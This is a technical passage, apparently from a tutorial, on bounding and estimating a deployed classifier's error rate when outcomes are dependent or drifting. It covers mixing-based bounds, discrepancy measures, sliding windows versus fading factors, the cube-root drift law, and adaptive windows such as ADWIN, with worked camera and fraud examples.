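Longer blocks make β(a) smaller but leave fewer blocks. With the camera's 10,000 frames, blocks of 50 would add 18 percentage points to the failure probability, more than the 5% that a 95% guarantee allows. Blocks of 100 add only 0.05 percentage points, but each group then has only 50 blocks, so the margin is 21 percentage points.

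The variance formula gave 2.6 points for the same data. The block bound is so much wider because it treats each block as a single outcome that could be anything from 0 to 1, and does not account for the averaging inside the block. Reaching a margin of one point takes about 6 million frames with the block bound and about 66,000 with the variance formula. The block bound is useful mainly because it proves that the average converges for any process that mixes fast enough, whatever the pattern of dependence.

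Mohri and Rostamizadeh need the argument for a harder problem, in which someone chooses among many models by their past errors. The winner's average is then too low, partly because the winner was lucky. For losses between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least 1−δ every model h in the class satisfies

true error of h ≤ average loss of h + R(μ) + √(ln(2/δ′)/(2μ)), where δ′ = δ − 2(μ−1)β(a)

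R(μ) is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit μ random plus and minus signs. One can estimate it from a subsample with one outcome per block.

Under algebraic mixing, with β(a) proportional to 1/aʳ, they set the number of blocks per group, μ, to ½ · n^((2r+1)/(2r+4)). For r = 2 and a million outcomes, that makes 2,812 blocks per group, each about 178 outcomes long. At r = 2, the last term of the bound shrinks like n^(−5/16), so halving it takes about nine times as much data.

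These bounds concern the error on a new example independent of the sample. In their work on stability, Mohri and Rostamizadeh call this the less realistic target, because the next example usually follows right after the sample and depends on it. After an error, the camera's probability of being wrong is 91% on the next frame, 41% on the tenth and practically 10% on the hundredth. The long-run average is a good forecast only for the last of these, even though nothing about the camera or the climate has changed.

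### Delay in place of blocks

*Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions* (Abélès, Clerico and Neu, 2024) uses an imaginary game to derive bounds for mixing data. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard form of such guarantees.) In each round, a player chooses a probability distribution over models. The player's penalty is the loss on the next example minus the true expected loss, averaged over the chosen distribution. The player sees each example only after a delay, so each choice uses information at least d steps old.

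The player's regret is the total cost minus what the player would have paid by using the actual trained model in every round. The gap between that model's true error and its average loss then equals the regret divided by n, minus the player's average cost. Mixing controls the second part. By the time an example arrives, it is nearly independent of the old information behind the player's choice, and the player's expected cost is therefore close to zero. With probability at least 1−δ,

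gap ≤ regret/n + φ_d + √(2d·ln(1/δ)/n)

where φ_d is the most by which the expected loss, given everything up to d steps earlier, can fall below its long-run value. Nobody has to play the game. It is enough to know that a player with low regret exists.

A fixed model does not learn, so the regret term is zero. For the camera, φ_d = 0.1 × 0.9ᵈ and the best delay is nine frames. After 10,000 frames, the long-run error rate is at most 11.2 points above the average, with 95% confidence. The block method gives an upper bound of 19 points above the average.

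Abélès and colleagues conclude that if φ_d falls like exp(−d/τ), dependence divides the effective sample size by roughly τ, apart from logarithmic factors. The camera's τ is 9.5, half the variance formula's factor of 19, so the two at least agree on the order of magnitude. If mixing is algebraic, with φ_d proportional to 1/d, the guaranteed margin shrinks only like n^(−1/3), and halving it takes eight times as much data.

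Researchers disagree about how much this result assumes. Abélès and colleagues describe their condition as a slight relaxation of β-mixing, since it concerns only the losses and only one direction. *Generalization Bounds for Dependent Data using Online-to-Batch Conversion*, which independently reached bounds of the same order, calls the condition much stronger than its own. Both descriptions seem partly right. The condition allows any dependence that doesn't affect the losses, which suits a monitor well, but it has to hold after every possible history, whereas β-mixing only limits an average over histories. The second paper's method needs no delay, but it requires a loss that changes smoothly with the model, which an error count doesn't do.

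### A target that moves

All of these results assume that the process is stationary, meaning that stretches of the same length have the same distribution whenever they start. Mixing doesn't imply this. Kuznetsov and Mohri (2016), in *Generalization bounds for non-stationary mixing processes*, give the example of independent normal variables whose mean at time t is t. Because the variables are independent, they mix as completely as possible, with β(k) = 0 for every k, but their distribution changes at every step.

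They proved the first bounds of this kind for data that both mix and drift. In its simpler form, the bound on the error at a target time u, given T = 2aμ outcomes, is

error at u ≤ average loss + complexity + (2/T)·Σ disc(t, u) + √(ln(2/δ′)/(8μ))

with δ′ as before. The new term contains the discrepancy, disc(t, u), which is the largest difference between the expected losses at times t and u that any model in the class shows.

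For a single fixed model, the discrepancy is |p(t) − p(u)|, the change in its error rate. A slightly tighter version of the theorem uses the difference between the error rate at u and the average of the past error rates, which is the lag bias. If the bank's error rate has jumped from 5% to 20%, with 10,000 outcomes before the jump and 10,000 after it, the tighter term is 7.5 points and the simpler one is 15. The theorem adds the lag bias to the margin but does not reduce it, and Kuznetsov and Mohri stress that their bounds may not converge however much data arrives.

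The discrepancy has the advantage of measuring only changes that matter for the models and loss in question. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's example of a benign shift, a change in the class prior alters the input distribution a great deal, but the classifier's discrepancy is practically zero.

The discrepancy also fades if the process settles down. If someone switches the camera on during a run of errors, the error probability starts high and falls towards 10%. The unlucky start adds about eight errors in total, no matter how many frames follow, so its effect on the average shrinks towards zero.

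Hanneke and Yang (2015), in *Statistical Learning under Nonstationary Mixing Processes*, keep the three sources of error apart. Their learner uses only every k-th of the last m examples, and at each step its expected excess error is at most

2 × (average drift since the examples used) + c·√(D/(m/k)) + (m/k)·β(k)

where D measures the complexity of the class and c is a constant. Looking further back reduces the sampling error in the second term but lets in more drift. Wider spacing reduces the dependence in the third term but leaves fewer examples. (The spacing is there for the sake of the proof, and a monitor shouldn't copy it. Every 20th of the camera's 10,000 frames would be worth 392 independent outcomes, while all of them together are worth 526.)

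Hanneke and Yang's learner requires only that the distribution's total movement grow more slowly than the length of the stream. It doesn't need to know how much the distribution moves at each step. A single jump satisfies this condition, but a seasonal stream doesn't, because its distribution moves by the same amount every year.

### When the discrepancy can be estimated

In later work, Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018), in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, dropped the mixing assumption altogether. They allow any weights w(t) on past outcomes and define the discrepancy through error probabilities given the past, the q(t) of the martingale argument. For a single fixed model, their bound becomes

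q(T+1) ≤ Σ w(t)·e(t) + disc(w) + √(2·ln(1/δ)·Σ w(t)²)

disc(w) = q(T+1) − Σ w(t)·q(t)

The last term of the bound is ordinary sampling noise. The discrepancy is the difficulty, since it contains the error probability for an example that nobody has seen yet. Kuznetsov and Mohri say plainly that one cannot estimate it without a further assumption. Theirs is that the last s outcomes resemble the next one. They split the discrepancy in two:

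disc(w) = [average of the last s values of q − Σ w(t)·q(t)] + [q(T+1) − average of the last s values of q]

We can measure the first bracket from the outcomes, up to sampling noise, because it compares two stretches of the past. The second compares the recent past with the future, so we have to assume it is small.

Suppose the bank looks at its data 1,000 outcomes after the jump and sets s to 1,000. The recent outcomes average about 20% and the full history 6.4%, so the estimate of the first bracket is 13.6 points. The theorem gives this estimate a margin of 7.4 points, so there is clear evidence that the full-history average is out of date. But these numbers would be nearly the same if the fraudsters had changed their methods again five minutes ago.

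The second bracket is small if the error rate changes slowly. If the rate moves by at most γ per outcome, the bracket is at most γ(s+1)/2. For a rise of 15 percentage points spread evenly over 10,000 outcomes, with s = 1,000, this bound is 0.75 points. No comparable bound holds if the error rate can change abruptly.

Kuznetsov and Mohri call their additional assumptions mild. Hanneke and Yang, writing about earlier versions of the discrepancy, say that estimating it takes "significant further restrictions on the process". "Mild" may be fair for a learner that has to forecast something anyway, but Hanneke and Yang's description seems closer for a monitor, because the bank is largely trying to find out whether the last thousand payments resemble the next ones.

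### Stationary, mixing and wrong about today

A process can also satisfy every assumption in the stationary theory and still have a long-run average error rate that never matches the current one. Suppose fraudsters attack the bank in waves. The classifier errs on 5% of payments in quiet periods and on 20% during attacks. After each payment, there is a one in 10,000 chance of switching from one kind of period to the other. Within a period, the outcomes are independent.

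If a fair coin decides the initial state, this process is stationary, with an error rate of 12.5% at every step. It also mixes exponentially. Knowing the current state changes the probability of an attack 50,000 payments later by about 0.002 percentage points. The theorems apply, so the average converges to 12.5%. A correct 95% interval runs from about 11.0% to 14.0% after a million payments, and from about 12.35% to 12.65% after 100 million. But the current error rate is always either 5% or 20%, so the average is always about 7.5 points away from it.

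The discrepancy in Kuznetsov and Mohri's first bound doesn't reflect the problem. It compares error rates averaged over all possible histories, which are 12.5% at every time, so the discrepancy is zero. Their 2016 work also bounds the error given the actual history, which is what the bank cares about. But that bound includes the term φ(s), where s is now the number of steps between the last outcome and the target. In this process, φ(s) is small only for targets so far ahead that the current state no longer matters.

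The discrepancy from 2018 does reflect it, since q(t) depends on the history. Some time after a switch, recent outcomes make it fairly clear which state the bank is in, so q(t) is close to either 5% or 20%, and the full-history average has a discrepancy of about 7.5 points in one direction or the other.

In one of Kuznetsov and Mohri's examples, a marker moves one step at a time around a ring of positions, and the chance of a step in either direction depends on the marker's position. Weighting all past moments equally generally leaves a discrepancy, which vanishes if all the weight goes to the past moments when the marker was at its current position. During an attack, the bank could likewise average only over earlier attacks, if somebody told it when the attacks had begun and ended.

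In the opposite case, the process never switches. Kuznetsov and Mohri consider a stream in which a coin flip at the start picks one of two examples, which then repeats forever. The stream is stationary, but it doesn't mix, because β(k) is 1/2 for every k. They use it to prove that learning can fail without mixing. For any learning algorithm, they can construct a stream of this kind on which the average error over both possible histories exceeds the best achievable by at least one half, with probability at least 1/8, for arbitrarily long samples.

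A fixed classifier that is right about one of the two examples and wrong about the other has an error rate of 50% averaged over both histories. Its running estimate stays at 0% or 100%, which is exactly the current error rate, and never gets closer to 50%. Mixing brings a running estimate close to the error rate averaged over all histories. Estimating the current rate instead requires that the averaged outcomes come from conditions like the current ones.

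### Elec2 and Airlines

Prati and de Faria measured the effect of dependence in two real data streams that are common benchmarks, Elec2 (electricity market data) and Airlines (flight delay data). On each, they trained a gradient-boosting classifier, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, then froze it and recorded its errors.

They used a fading average with α = 0.98, which on independent data has an effective sample size of 99. If the outcomes are correlated, one has to divide this by

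κ = 1 + 2·Σ αᵈ·ρ(d), with d running from 1 upwards

The formula resembles the one for the plain average, except that αᵈ reduces the contribution of correlations between distant outcomes, because a fading average never gives much weight to two outcomes that are far apart. For the camera, κ would be 16 instead of 19.

To remove drift, Prati and de Faria first subtracted a moving average over 1,001 steps. They then computed κ from the correlations at distances of up to 1,500 steps. κ was 8.8 on Elec2 and 1.04 on Airlines. The Elec2 estimate is therefore based on the equivalent of about 11 independent outcomes, and its interval should be three times as wide as usual. On Airlines, the usual calculation is almost right. To check the Elec2 result, they measured the variance of the fading average directly. It was 9.0 times the value for independent outcomes, close to the predicted 8.8.

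They did the same for recall, the share of actual positives that the classifier recognizes, and for specificity, the share of actual negatives that it recognizes. They also tried a shortcut that uses only the correlation between successive outcomes and assumes that correlation fades geometrically, as it does for the camera.

| Stream and measure | κ from many distances | κ from the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
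| Elec2, recall | 20.8 | 5.3 |
| Elec2, specificity | 13.3 | 4.0 |
| Airlines, recall | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Airlines, specificity | 1.6 | 2.4 |

On Elec2, the shortcut gives less than a third of the measured value in both rows, because real correlations fade more slowly than geometric ones. On Airlines, it gives too high a value. Oddly, the errors on Airlines look almost independent, while recall and specificity do not. One possible reason is that the classifier predicts delays too often for a while and then too rarely, so recall rises when specificity falls and the two changes partly cancel in the overall error rate.

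The bank that suffers attacks in waves is an extreme case of slowly fading correlations. Successive outcomes have a correlation of only 0.05, so the shortcut gives a κ of 1.1. The true value is about 6 for a fading average with α = 0.98 and about 515 for a long full-history average. Correlations this weak can still add up to a large κ when they persist for thousands of outcomes.

It also shows why 8.8 is hard to interpret. Within each period the bank's outcomes are independent, and the whole excess comes from changes in the error rate. Prati and de Faria say that their factor also includes any drift the moving average left in, and that they did not separate this drift from dependence. Subtracting a moving average over 1,001 steps removes most of a change that lasts 10,000 steps but leaves most of one that lasts 200. It can also remove dependence that belongs in κ, for example when fog lasts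 for several thousand frames.

A better filter would not solve this, because the same outcomes fit both descriptions. The bank's outcomes are independent with a changing error rate if we treat the dates of the attacks as fixed, but dependent with a constant error rate of 12.5% if we treat the dates as random. A monitor records only one history, and no test on it alone can tell a random sequence of attacks from a fixed one. Outside information, such as weather records or a second camera in another town, can help, and so can deciding which time scale matters.

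The operator of a model on Elec2 needs to know which description is right, because the two call for opposite remedies. If the factor of 8.8 comes from dependence around a stable error rate, the fading average needs a memory at least about nine times as long to match its precision on independent data. If the factor comes from changes in the error rate, a longer memory adds lag bias, and the operator may need a shorter one.

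## Fixed windows and fading factors

A sliding window of length W and a fading factor α both limit how much of the past counts. A shorter memory reduces the lag bias but leaves less data to average, so the estimate becomes noisier. To see how the two effects trade off, we again assume that the outcomes are independent.

### Matching a fading factor to a window

Let s² be the variance of one outcome. A weighted average then has variance s²·Σ w(k)². A window has W weights of 1/W, which gives s²/W, so its effective sample size is simply W. A fading average that has run for a long time gives an outcome k steps old the weight (1−α)αᵏ, and

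Σ w(k)² = (1−α)²·(1 + α² + α⁴ + …) = (1−α)²/(1−α²) = (1−α)/(1+α)

Its effective sample size is therefore (1+α)/(1−α). For α = 0.999 that is 1,999. Prati and de Faria distinguish this number from the memory horizon, 1/(1−α), which is only 1,000. The horizon is easy to mistake for an equivalent window length, but a fading average with α = 0.999 is as precise as a window of 1,999 outcomes. A fading average has the same variance as a window of length W if

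α = (W−1)/(W+1)

Now suppose the error rate rises steadily by v per step. An outcome that is k steps old had an error probability v·k below the current one, so the lag bias is v times the average age of the outcomes, counted with their weights. In a window, the ages run from 0 to W−1 and average (W−1)/2. In a fading average, the average age is Σ k·(1−α)αᵏ = α/(1−α). The lags are

window: v(W−1)/2

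fading average: vα/(1−α)

Substituting the matched α gives α/(1−α) = (W−1)/2, so the two lags are equal. If the bank's error rate climbs steadily from 5% to 20% over 10,000 payments, v is 0.000015, and a window of 1,000 and its matching fading average both underestimate it by 0.75 percentage points. Neither has a statistical advantage under a steady rise.

### After a jump

Once m new outcomes have arrived after a jump in the error rate, outcomes from before the jump make up a share 1−m/W of the window, which falls to zero when m reaches W. In the fading average, their share of the weight is αᵐ, which shrinks but never reaches zero. The table shows the expected readings after the fraud classifier's error rate jumps from 5% to 20%, for a window of 1,000 outcomes and the matching fading average (α = 0.998).

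| Outcomes since the jump | Window | Fading average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 250 | 8.8% | 10.9% |
| 500 | 12.5% | 14.5% |
| 800 | 17.0% | 17.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.0% | 18.0% |
| 1,500 | 20.0% | 19.3% |
| 2,000 | 20.0% | 19.7% |

The fading average is closer at first because it gives the newest outcomes about twice the weight that the window gives them. For large W, the matched αᵐ is close to exp(−2m/W), which equals 1−m/W when m is about 0.8·W. After that the window is closer. The fading average covers half the jump in 347 outcomes, the window in 500. But the window comes within one point of the new rate after 934 outcomes, and the fading average takes about 1,354. (The full-history average, with 10,000 good outcomes behind it, took 140,000.)

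The early advantage and the late disadvantage cancel exactly, because the old shares sum to (W−1)/2 for both estimates over all the steps after the jump. Their lags also agree under a steady rise, since a steady rise amounts to a long series of small jumps.

Gama and colleagues tested both estimates on four artificial streams, each with one abrupt change. They used two kinds of decision tree, giving eight combinations of stream and model, and ran each combination ten times. They fed the estimates to the Page–Hinkley test, which keeps a running sum of how far each input exceeds the average of past inputs plus an allowance, and raises an alarm when the sum rises far enough above its lowest point. When the test used the full-history average, it missed the change in seven combinations and took an average of 19,698 examples to detect it in the eighth. With windows and fading factors, it nearly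 always found the change, but took longer when the estimate had a longer memory. In one combination, the average delay grew from 725 examples with a window of 1,000 to 2,162 with a window of 5,000.

Gama and colleagues concluded that fading factors detect change faster than windows. If we pair their five fading factors with their five windows in order of length, fading had the shorter average delay in 38 of 40 comparisons. But the pairs aren't matched for variance. In each pair, the fading average has only about two thirds of the window's effective sample size, or slightly more (666 versus 1,000 for the factor 0.997), so some of its speed comes from having a shorter memory.

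The results also contain a fairer comparison, because a factor of 0.999 matches a window of 2,000 almost perfectly. With these settings, fading was faster in the four combinations with the shortest delays, and the window was faster in the four with the longest. This is roughly what the crossing curves would suggest, though several of the differences are smaller than the spread between runs.

### Memory, and bursts that leave the window

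Fading doesn't require the monitor to store past outcomes, which Gama and colleagues call a strong advantage. The memory saved hardly matters for a single error rate, since an outcome takes one bit and a window of 5,000 fits in 625 bytes. It matters more for small sensors, or for a bank that keeps a separate estimate for each of a million merchants. Windows of 1,000 outcomes would then take 125 megabytes, while fading averages would take about 16 megabytes. A monitor that also estimates recall or precision has to store pairs of predictions and labels, which take more space. For very large windows, Gama and colleagues suggest exponential histograms, which save memory by storing approximate counts for groups of outcomes.

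A more serious drawback of windows is that the reading can change because of something that happened long ago. Suppose the bank's error rate is 5%, except for one bad batch of 50 payments in which the classifier errs on 80%. The error rate over a window of 1,000 payments rises to about 8.8% during the batch and stays there for the next 950 payments. It then drops back to 5% over 50 payments as the batch leaves the window. An operator looking at the chart then sees a sudden improvement and may credit whatever the bank changed that morning. Prati and de Faria attribute these steps to the window's hard edge.

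The matching fading average jumps to about 12.1%, then declines smoothly to 7.6% after 500 more payments and 6.0% after 1,000. This avoids the false improvement, but the initial jump is larger than the window's, and the old batch still has some effect on the average after it has left the window.

The same thing happens constantly on a smaller scale. On stable data, the outcome leaving the window varies as much as the one entering it, so half of the variance in the estimate's step-to-step changes comes from outcomes that are W steps old.

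### The best window under a steady rise

The mean squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias. For a window under a steady rise,

mean squared error = s²/W + v²(W−1)²/4

For all but very short windows we can replace W−1 by W. Setting the derivative to zero then gives −s²/W² + v²W/2 = 0, and therefore

W = (2s²/v²)^(1/3)

Near the end of the bank's slow rise, the error rate is about 20%, so s² is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. With v = 0.000015, the formula gives a window of about 1,120 outcomes. If the same rise takes 1,000 payments, v is ten times as large and the best window is about 240 outcomes.

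| Duration of the rise from 5% to 20% | Best W | Matching α | Lag bias | Standard deviation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 outcomes | 5,220 | 0.9996 | 0.4 points | 0.6 points | 0.7 points |
| 10,000 outcomes | 1,120 | 0.998 | 0.8 points | 1.2 points | 1.5 points |
| 1,000 outcomes | 240 | 0.992 | 1.8 points | 2.6 points | 3.1 points |

At the best W, the squared lag is always half the variance, and the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is about 1.09·(s²v)^(1/3). Ten times faster drift makes the best window 4.6 times shorter and the typical error 2.2 times larger.

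The best window also depends on the error rate, because rare errors are less noisy. At the beginning of the slow rise, when the classifier errs on 5% of payments, s² is 0.0475 and the best W is about 750. If outcomes come in runs, s² has to be multiplied by the factor κ from the discussion of dependence, but the best W grows only with the cube root of s², so a factor of 8.8 would about double it.

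Zaidi, Webb and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inter-relationships among Drift rate, Forgetting rate, Bias/variance profile and Error*, found a similar pattern for models that forget their training data. They generated streams in which half of the attributes drifted after every tenth example, and trained three related classifiers on the last 20, 50 or 500 examples. Under medium-speed drift, the lowest error of any classifier came with 50 examples. Under fast drift, the simplest classifier, naive Bayes, did best with 20, but the two more complex classifiers did better with longer windows. Zaidi and colleagues explain that no window could give these classifiers good estimates of the drifting quantities, but longer windows improved their estimates of the few that stayed fixed.

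Exponential decay is another name for fading. Under fast drift, the best naive Bayes classifier had an error of 25% with a window and 19% with exponential decay. But the decay rate used gives an effective sample size of about 13, compared with 20 for the window, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the shape of the weights.

### The cube-root law

A real error rate rarely rises in a straight line. Suppose we know only that it moves by at most Δ per step, in either direction. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) bounds the error of a window's estimate by a drift term of (W−1)Δ plus a noise term of order √(1/W). The sum is smallest when W is of order Δ^(−2/3), and the bound is then of order Δ^(1/3). These are the same powers as in the formulas for a steady rise. A steady rise or fall at the full speed Δ is the worst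 case for a window's lag, since any reversal brings the old error rates closer to the current one.

Under continual drift, the error is proportional to the cube root of the drift rate, so it halves only if the drift becomes eight times slower. Waiting for more outcomes doesn't help, whereas on i.i.d. data an operator can halve the error by waiting for four times as many.

A more sophisticated estimator can't avoid this without further assumptions. Consider two possible histories. In one, the error rate has stayed at 20%, and in the other, it was 20% until r steps ago and has risen by Δ per step since. The current error rates differ by rΔ, but the data differ only slightly, because most of the rise is recent. The best test between the two histories separates them by about √(r³Δ²/(3s²)) standard deviations. With Δ = 0.000015 and s² = 0.16, this is one standard deviation when r = 1,290, and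 the current error rates are then 1.9 points apart. An estimate that is right under one history is therefore 1.9 points wrong under the other, and the bank can't reliably tell from the data which history it has. Setting the separation to one standard deviation and solving for r gives a length of order Δ^(−2/3), and multiplying by Δ gives an error of order Δ^(1/3).

Mazzetto (2024) states the general result in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*. When a distribution over k possible values moves by at most Δ per step, the best achievable worst-case error in estimating it is of order (kΔ)^(1/3). This applies directly to monitoring a model's error rate, because each prediction is either right or wrong (k = 2) and the distance between two such distributions is the difference between their error rates.

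Assuming more about how the error rate changes can give a better estimate. If the bank knew that its error rate had risen in a straight line for 10,000 payments, it could fit a line to them and use the line's latest value. This estimate has no lag and a standard deviation of at most 0.8 points, compared with a typical error of 1.5 points for the best window. But if the rate had stopped rising halfway through, the estimate would be 1.9 points too high.

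The assumption of a bounded change per step goes back to *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution* (Bartlett, 1992), which studies how well a learner can do when the examples drift. Its main bound contains Δ^(1/2) rather than Δ^(1/3) because it assumes that a fixed rule determines every label without noise. A learner's error then falls roughly like 1/W, and balancing 1/W against WΔ gives a square root. The cube root appears when the labels can be noisy and drift along with the examples. *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* (Barve and Long, 1996) proves that a learner can come within ε of the best rule in a class of complexity d if the drift per step is at most of order ε³/d, apart from a logarithmic factor, and that no learner can tolerate drift of a larger order. Solving for ε gives (dΔ)^(1/3). For a monitor, d is a constant because a monitor scores one model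 instead of choosing among many.

### When the speed of drift is unknown

All these formulas need v or Δ. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, call a known bound on the drift an unrealistic assumption and say methods that rely on it are unusable in practice. This seems too harsh when the operator roughly knows the drift speed. Because W depends on v only through v^(2/3), and the error curve is flat around its minimum, misjudging v by a factor of two raises the typical error by only 9% to 12%. But misjudging it by a factor of 100 makes the error nearly four times the minimum if the window is too short, and about 12 times if it is too long.

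When the error rate rises steadily, a window that is somewhat too short is safer than one that is somewhat too long. *Sliding-Window Detection of Hidden Regimes under Stochastic Switching* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for a process that switches at random between hidden states, where the window is used to identify the current state. Error again changes little near the best window length, but a somewhat longer window is safer than a somewhat shorter one. This is likely because a few extra outcomes greatly reduce the chance of picking the wrong state and only slightly delay the response to a rare switch. Windows much longer than a typical stay in one state still perform poorly. The paper also shows that, at least when switches in both directions are equally likely, the accuracy of an estimated switching rate depends on how many switches have occurred, not on the length of the record.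 For example, a record of a million payments with four fraud waves gives only a rough estimate of how often waves occur.

Choosing W from a quiet period doesn't avoid the problem, because noise is the only source of error on stable data, so any comparison favours the longest window. While the bank's error rate stays at 5%, the standard deviation is 0.65 points with a window of 1,120 and 0.22 points with one of 10,000. Gama and colleagues describe a rule that also accounts only for noise. It computes how many outcomes a chosen margin requires, which is at most 10,000 for a margin of one point.

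Suppose the bank therefore chooses a window of 10,000 payments, and the slow rise begins. When the error rate reaches 20%, the window covers the whole rise and the estimate is about 12.5%. That is 7.5 points too low, about five times the typical error of the best window, yet the usual 95% interval extends only 0.6 points to either side. After a sudden jump to 20%, the estimate would take about 9,300 payments to come within a point of the new rate, compared with about 1,050 for the shorter window.

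Copying a window from a turbulent period also makes the reading noisy. With W = 240 and a steady error rate of 5%, the reading often varies between about 2% and 8%, which will cause false alarms if the bank reacts to every peak. For a rare class, a window this short may contain no examples at all. But the operator can see this noise on the chart and calculate its size from W and the reading. With a window that is too long, the chart shows a smooth line with a narrow interval, and the operator can't tell from it that the line is 7.5 points too low.

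## Windows that choose their own length

The best window length depends on how fast the error rate is moving, which the bank doesn't know and which can change from month to month. An adaptive window adjusts its length by comparing error rates in different stretches of past outcomes. If the last 1,000 payments have a much higher error rate than the 9,000 before them, a window of 10,000 is too long. It is hard to decide how large the difference must be to shorten the window, because two stretches can differ by chance even when nothing has changed.

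### ADWIN

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced ADWIN, which has become a standard method in stream mining. It works like this:

1. Add the newest outcome to the window.
2. Look at every way of cutting the window into an older part with n₀ outcomes and a newer part with n₁.
3. If the averages of the two parts differ by at least ε_cut for some cut, drop the older part.
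4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no cut gives such a difference. The average of the remaining outcomes is the estimate.

With n = n₀ + n₁, the threshold is

ε_cut = √[ (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) · ln(4n/δ) / 2 ]

This comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If the error rate is constant, the averages of the two parts differ by ε or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2ε²/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁)). At ε = ε_cut, that probability is δ/(2n). There are fewer than n cuts, so the chance that any of them causes a false alarm is below δ/2. (A later paper by Bifet and Gavaldà, *Adaptive Parameter-free Learning from Evolving Data Streams*, prints a threshold that is smaller by a factor of √2, which Hoeffding's inequality doesn't support.)

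The same paper gives two guarantees for each single step. If the error rate has been constant throughout the window, ADWIN shrinks the window with probability at most δ. If the window can be split into an older and a newer part whose average error rates differ by more than 2·ε_cut, ADWIN drops at least the older part with probability at least 1−δ.

For the jump from 5% to 20% after 10,000 good outcomes, with δ = 5%, the expected difference reaches the threshold about 310 payments after the jump, so ADWIN typically cuts the window around then. The second part of the guarantee applies only after about 1,390 payments. ADWIN compresses old outcomes into groups, so it doesn't have to store the whole window or try every cut. Its memory and its computation per outcome grow only with the logarithm of the window length.

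Gradual change is harder for it. If the error rate rises by v per payment, the two halves of a window of length W differ by vW/2 on average. Setting this equal to the threshold gives

W = [8·ln(4W/δ)/v²]^(1/3)

For the bank's slow rise, with v = 0.000015, that is about 7,800 payments, compared with about 1,120 for the best fixed window. Just before the cut, the average would be nearly 6 percentage points too low, though chance will often trigger a cut somewhat earlier. Both lengths depend on the same power of v, but a larger constant makes this window seven times as long. The constant is larger partly because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, and partly because the method tests so many cuts while keeping false alarms rare.

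Komiyama, Fouché and Honda (2021), in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, found a gap in the original proof. It treats the window length as a fixed number, although ADWIN chooses the length by looking at the outcomes. They closed the gap by bounding every stretch of the stream at once. A stream of T outcomes has at most T² stretches, and with probability at least 1−2/T, the average of every stretch of length n lies within

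√(3·ln(T)/(2n))

of the average error rate over that stretch. It then makes no difference how ADWIN picks its window. Their threshold is the sum of these margins for the two parts. In the fraud example with T = 20,000, it would delay the first cut from about 310 payments to about 1,200.

With this threshold, they bounded the sum of the estimate's absolute errors over T steps. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound is of order √T if the error rate never changes and √(MT) if it jumps M times. If the error rate moves by at most Δ = T^(−d) per step, the bound is of order T^(1−d/3), or an average of Δ^(1/3) per step. ADWIN therefore achieves the cube-root rate without knowing Δ.

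The bound for jumps doesn't depend on their size, which Komiyama and colleagues call somewhat surprising. The reason is that a jump too small for ADWIN to detect also distorts the average only slightly.

### Scoring every window

ADWIN makes a yes-or-no decision at every cut. Han and colleagues instead score every window by its estimated total error and use the window with the lowest score. They divide the stream into periods, such as days. They assume that all outcomes are independent and that those within a period share a distribution, which can change in any way from one period to the next.

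For the window of the last k periods, let a(k) be the average loss, n(k) the number of outcomes and v(k) their sample standard deviation. The first part of the score is an allowance for noise. For losses between 0 and 1 and at least two outcomes, it is

noise(k) = v(k)·√[2·ln(2/δ′)/n(k)] + 8·ln(2/δ′)/[3·(n(k)−1)]

where δ′ sets how cautious the method is. (With a single outcome, the allowance is 1.) The first term resembles the usual interval. The second is there because a short window can have a small sample variance by luck.

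The second part of the score estimates the bias. Nobody can compare a(k) with the current error rate, so the method compares it with the averages of shorter windows, which contain fewer old outcomes. It counts a difference only as far as it exceeds the noise allowances of both windows:

bias(k) = the largest value of |a(k) − a(i)| − noise(k) − noise(i) over all i ≤ k, or 0 if that is negative

The idea comes from a method by Goldenshluger and Lepski for deciding how strongly to smooth a curve.

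Suppose the bank has eight periods of 1,024 payments each, with an error rate of 5% in the first six and 20% in the last two. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the observed error rates equal the true ones. The fourth and fifth columns of the table use δ′ = 0.05/24, the value the theorem below requires for a 95% guarantee. The last column uses the settings from Han and colleagues' experiments, δ′ = 0.1 and no second noise term.

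| Periods in the window | Average | Noise allowance, theorem | Bias estimate, theorem | Score, theorem | Score, experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.00% | 6.42 | 0 | 6.42 | 3.06 |
| 2 | 20.00% | 4.17 | 0 | 4.17 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 15.00% | 2.98 | 0 | 2.98 | 2.84 |
| 4 | 12.50% | 2.36 | 0.97 | 3.33 | 5.34 |
| 8 | 8.75% | 1.38 | 5.70 | 7.08 | 9.09 |

(The allowances, bias estimates and scores are in percentage points, and the windows left out have higher scores than the best one in either version.)

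With the theorem's settings, the method picks a window of three periods and estimates the error rate at 15%, although a window of two would give the correct 20%. The averages of the two windows differ by 5 points, less than their joint noise allowance of 7.15 points, so the method detects no bias and picks the longer window because it has less noise. With the experiments' settings, the joint allowance is only 3.7 points, and the method picks the right window.

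### The oracle inequality

An oracle inequality compares a method with an imaginary competitor who knows what the method has to guess. Here the competitor knows the drift. Let drift(k) be the largest difference between the current error rate and the error rate in any of the last k periods, and let σ(k) be the true standard deviation of the outcomes, averaged as a variance over the window. If t is the number of periods and δ′ = δ/(3t), then with probability at least 1−δ the error of the chosen estimate is at most

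3 · min over k of { 3·√L·drift(k) + σ(k)·√[2L/n(k)] + 10·L/n(k) }, where L = ln(6t/δ)

Apart from constants and logarithms, this is the best compromise between drift and noise that any window offers. The proof has four main steps.

1. By a version of Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance where Hoeffding's uses only the range, every a(k) is very likely to lie within drift(k) + noise(k) of the current error rate. The rest of the argument assumes that this holds for all k.
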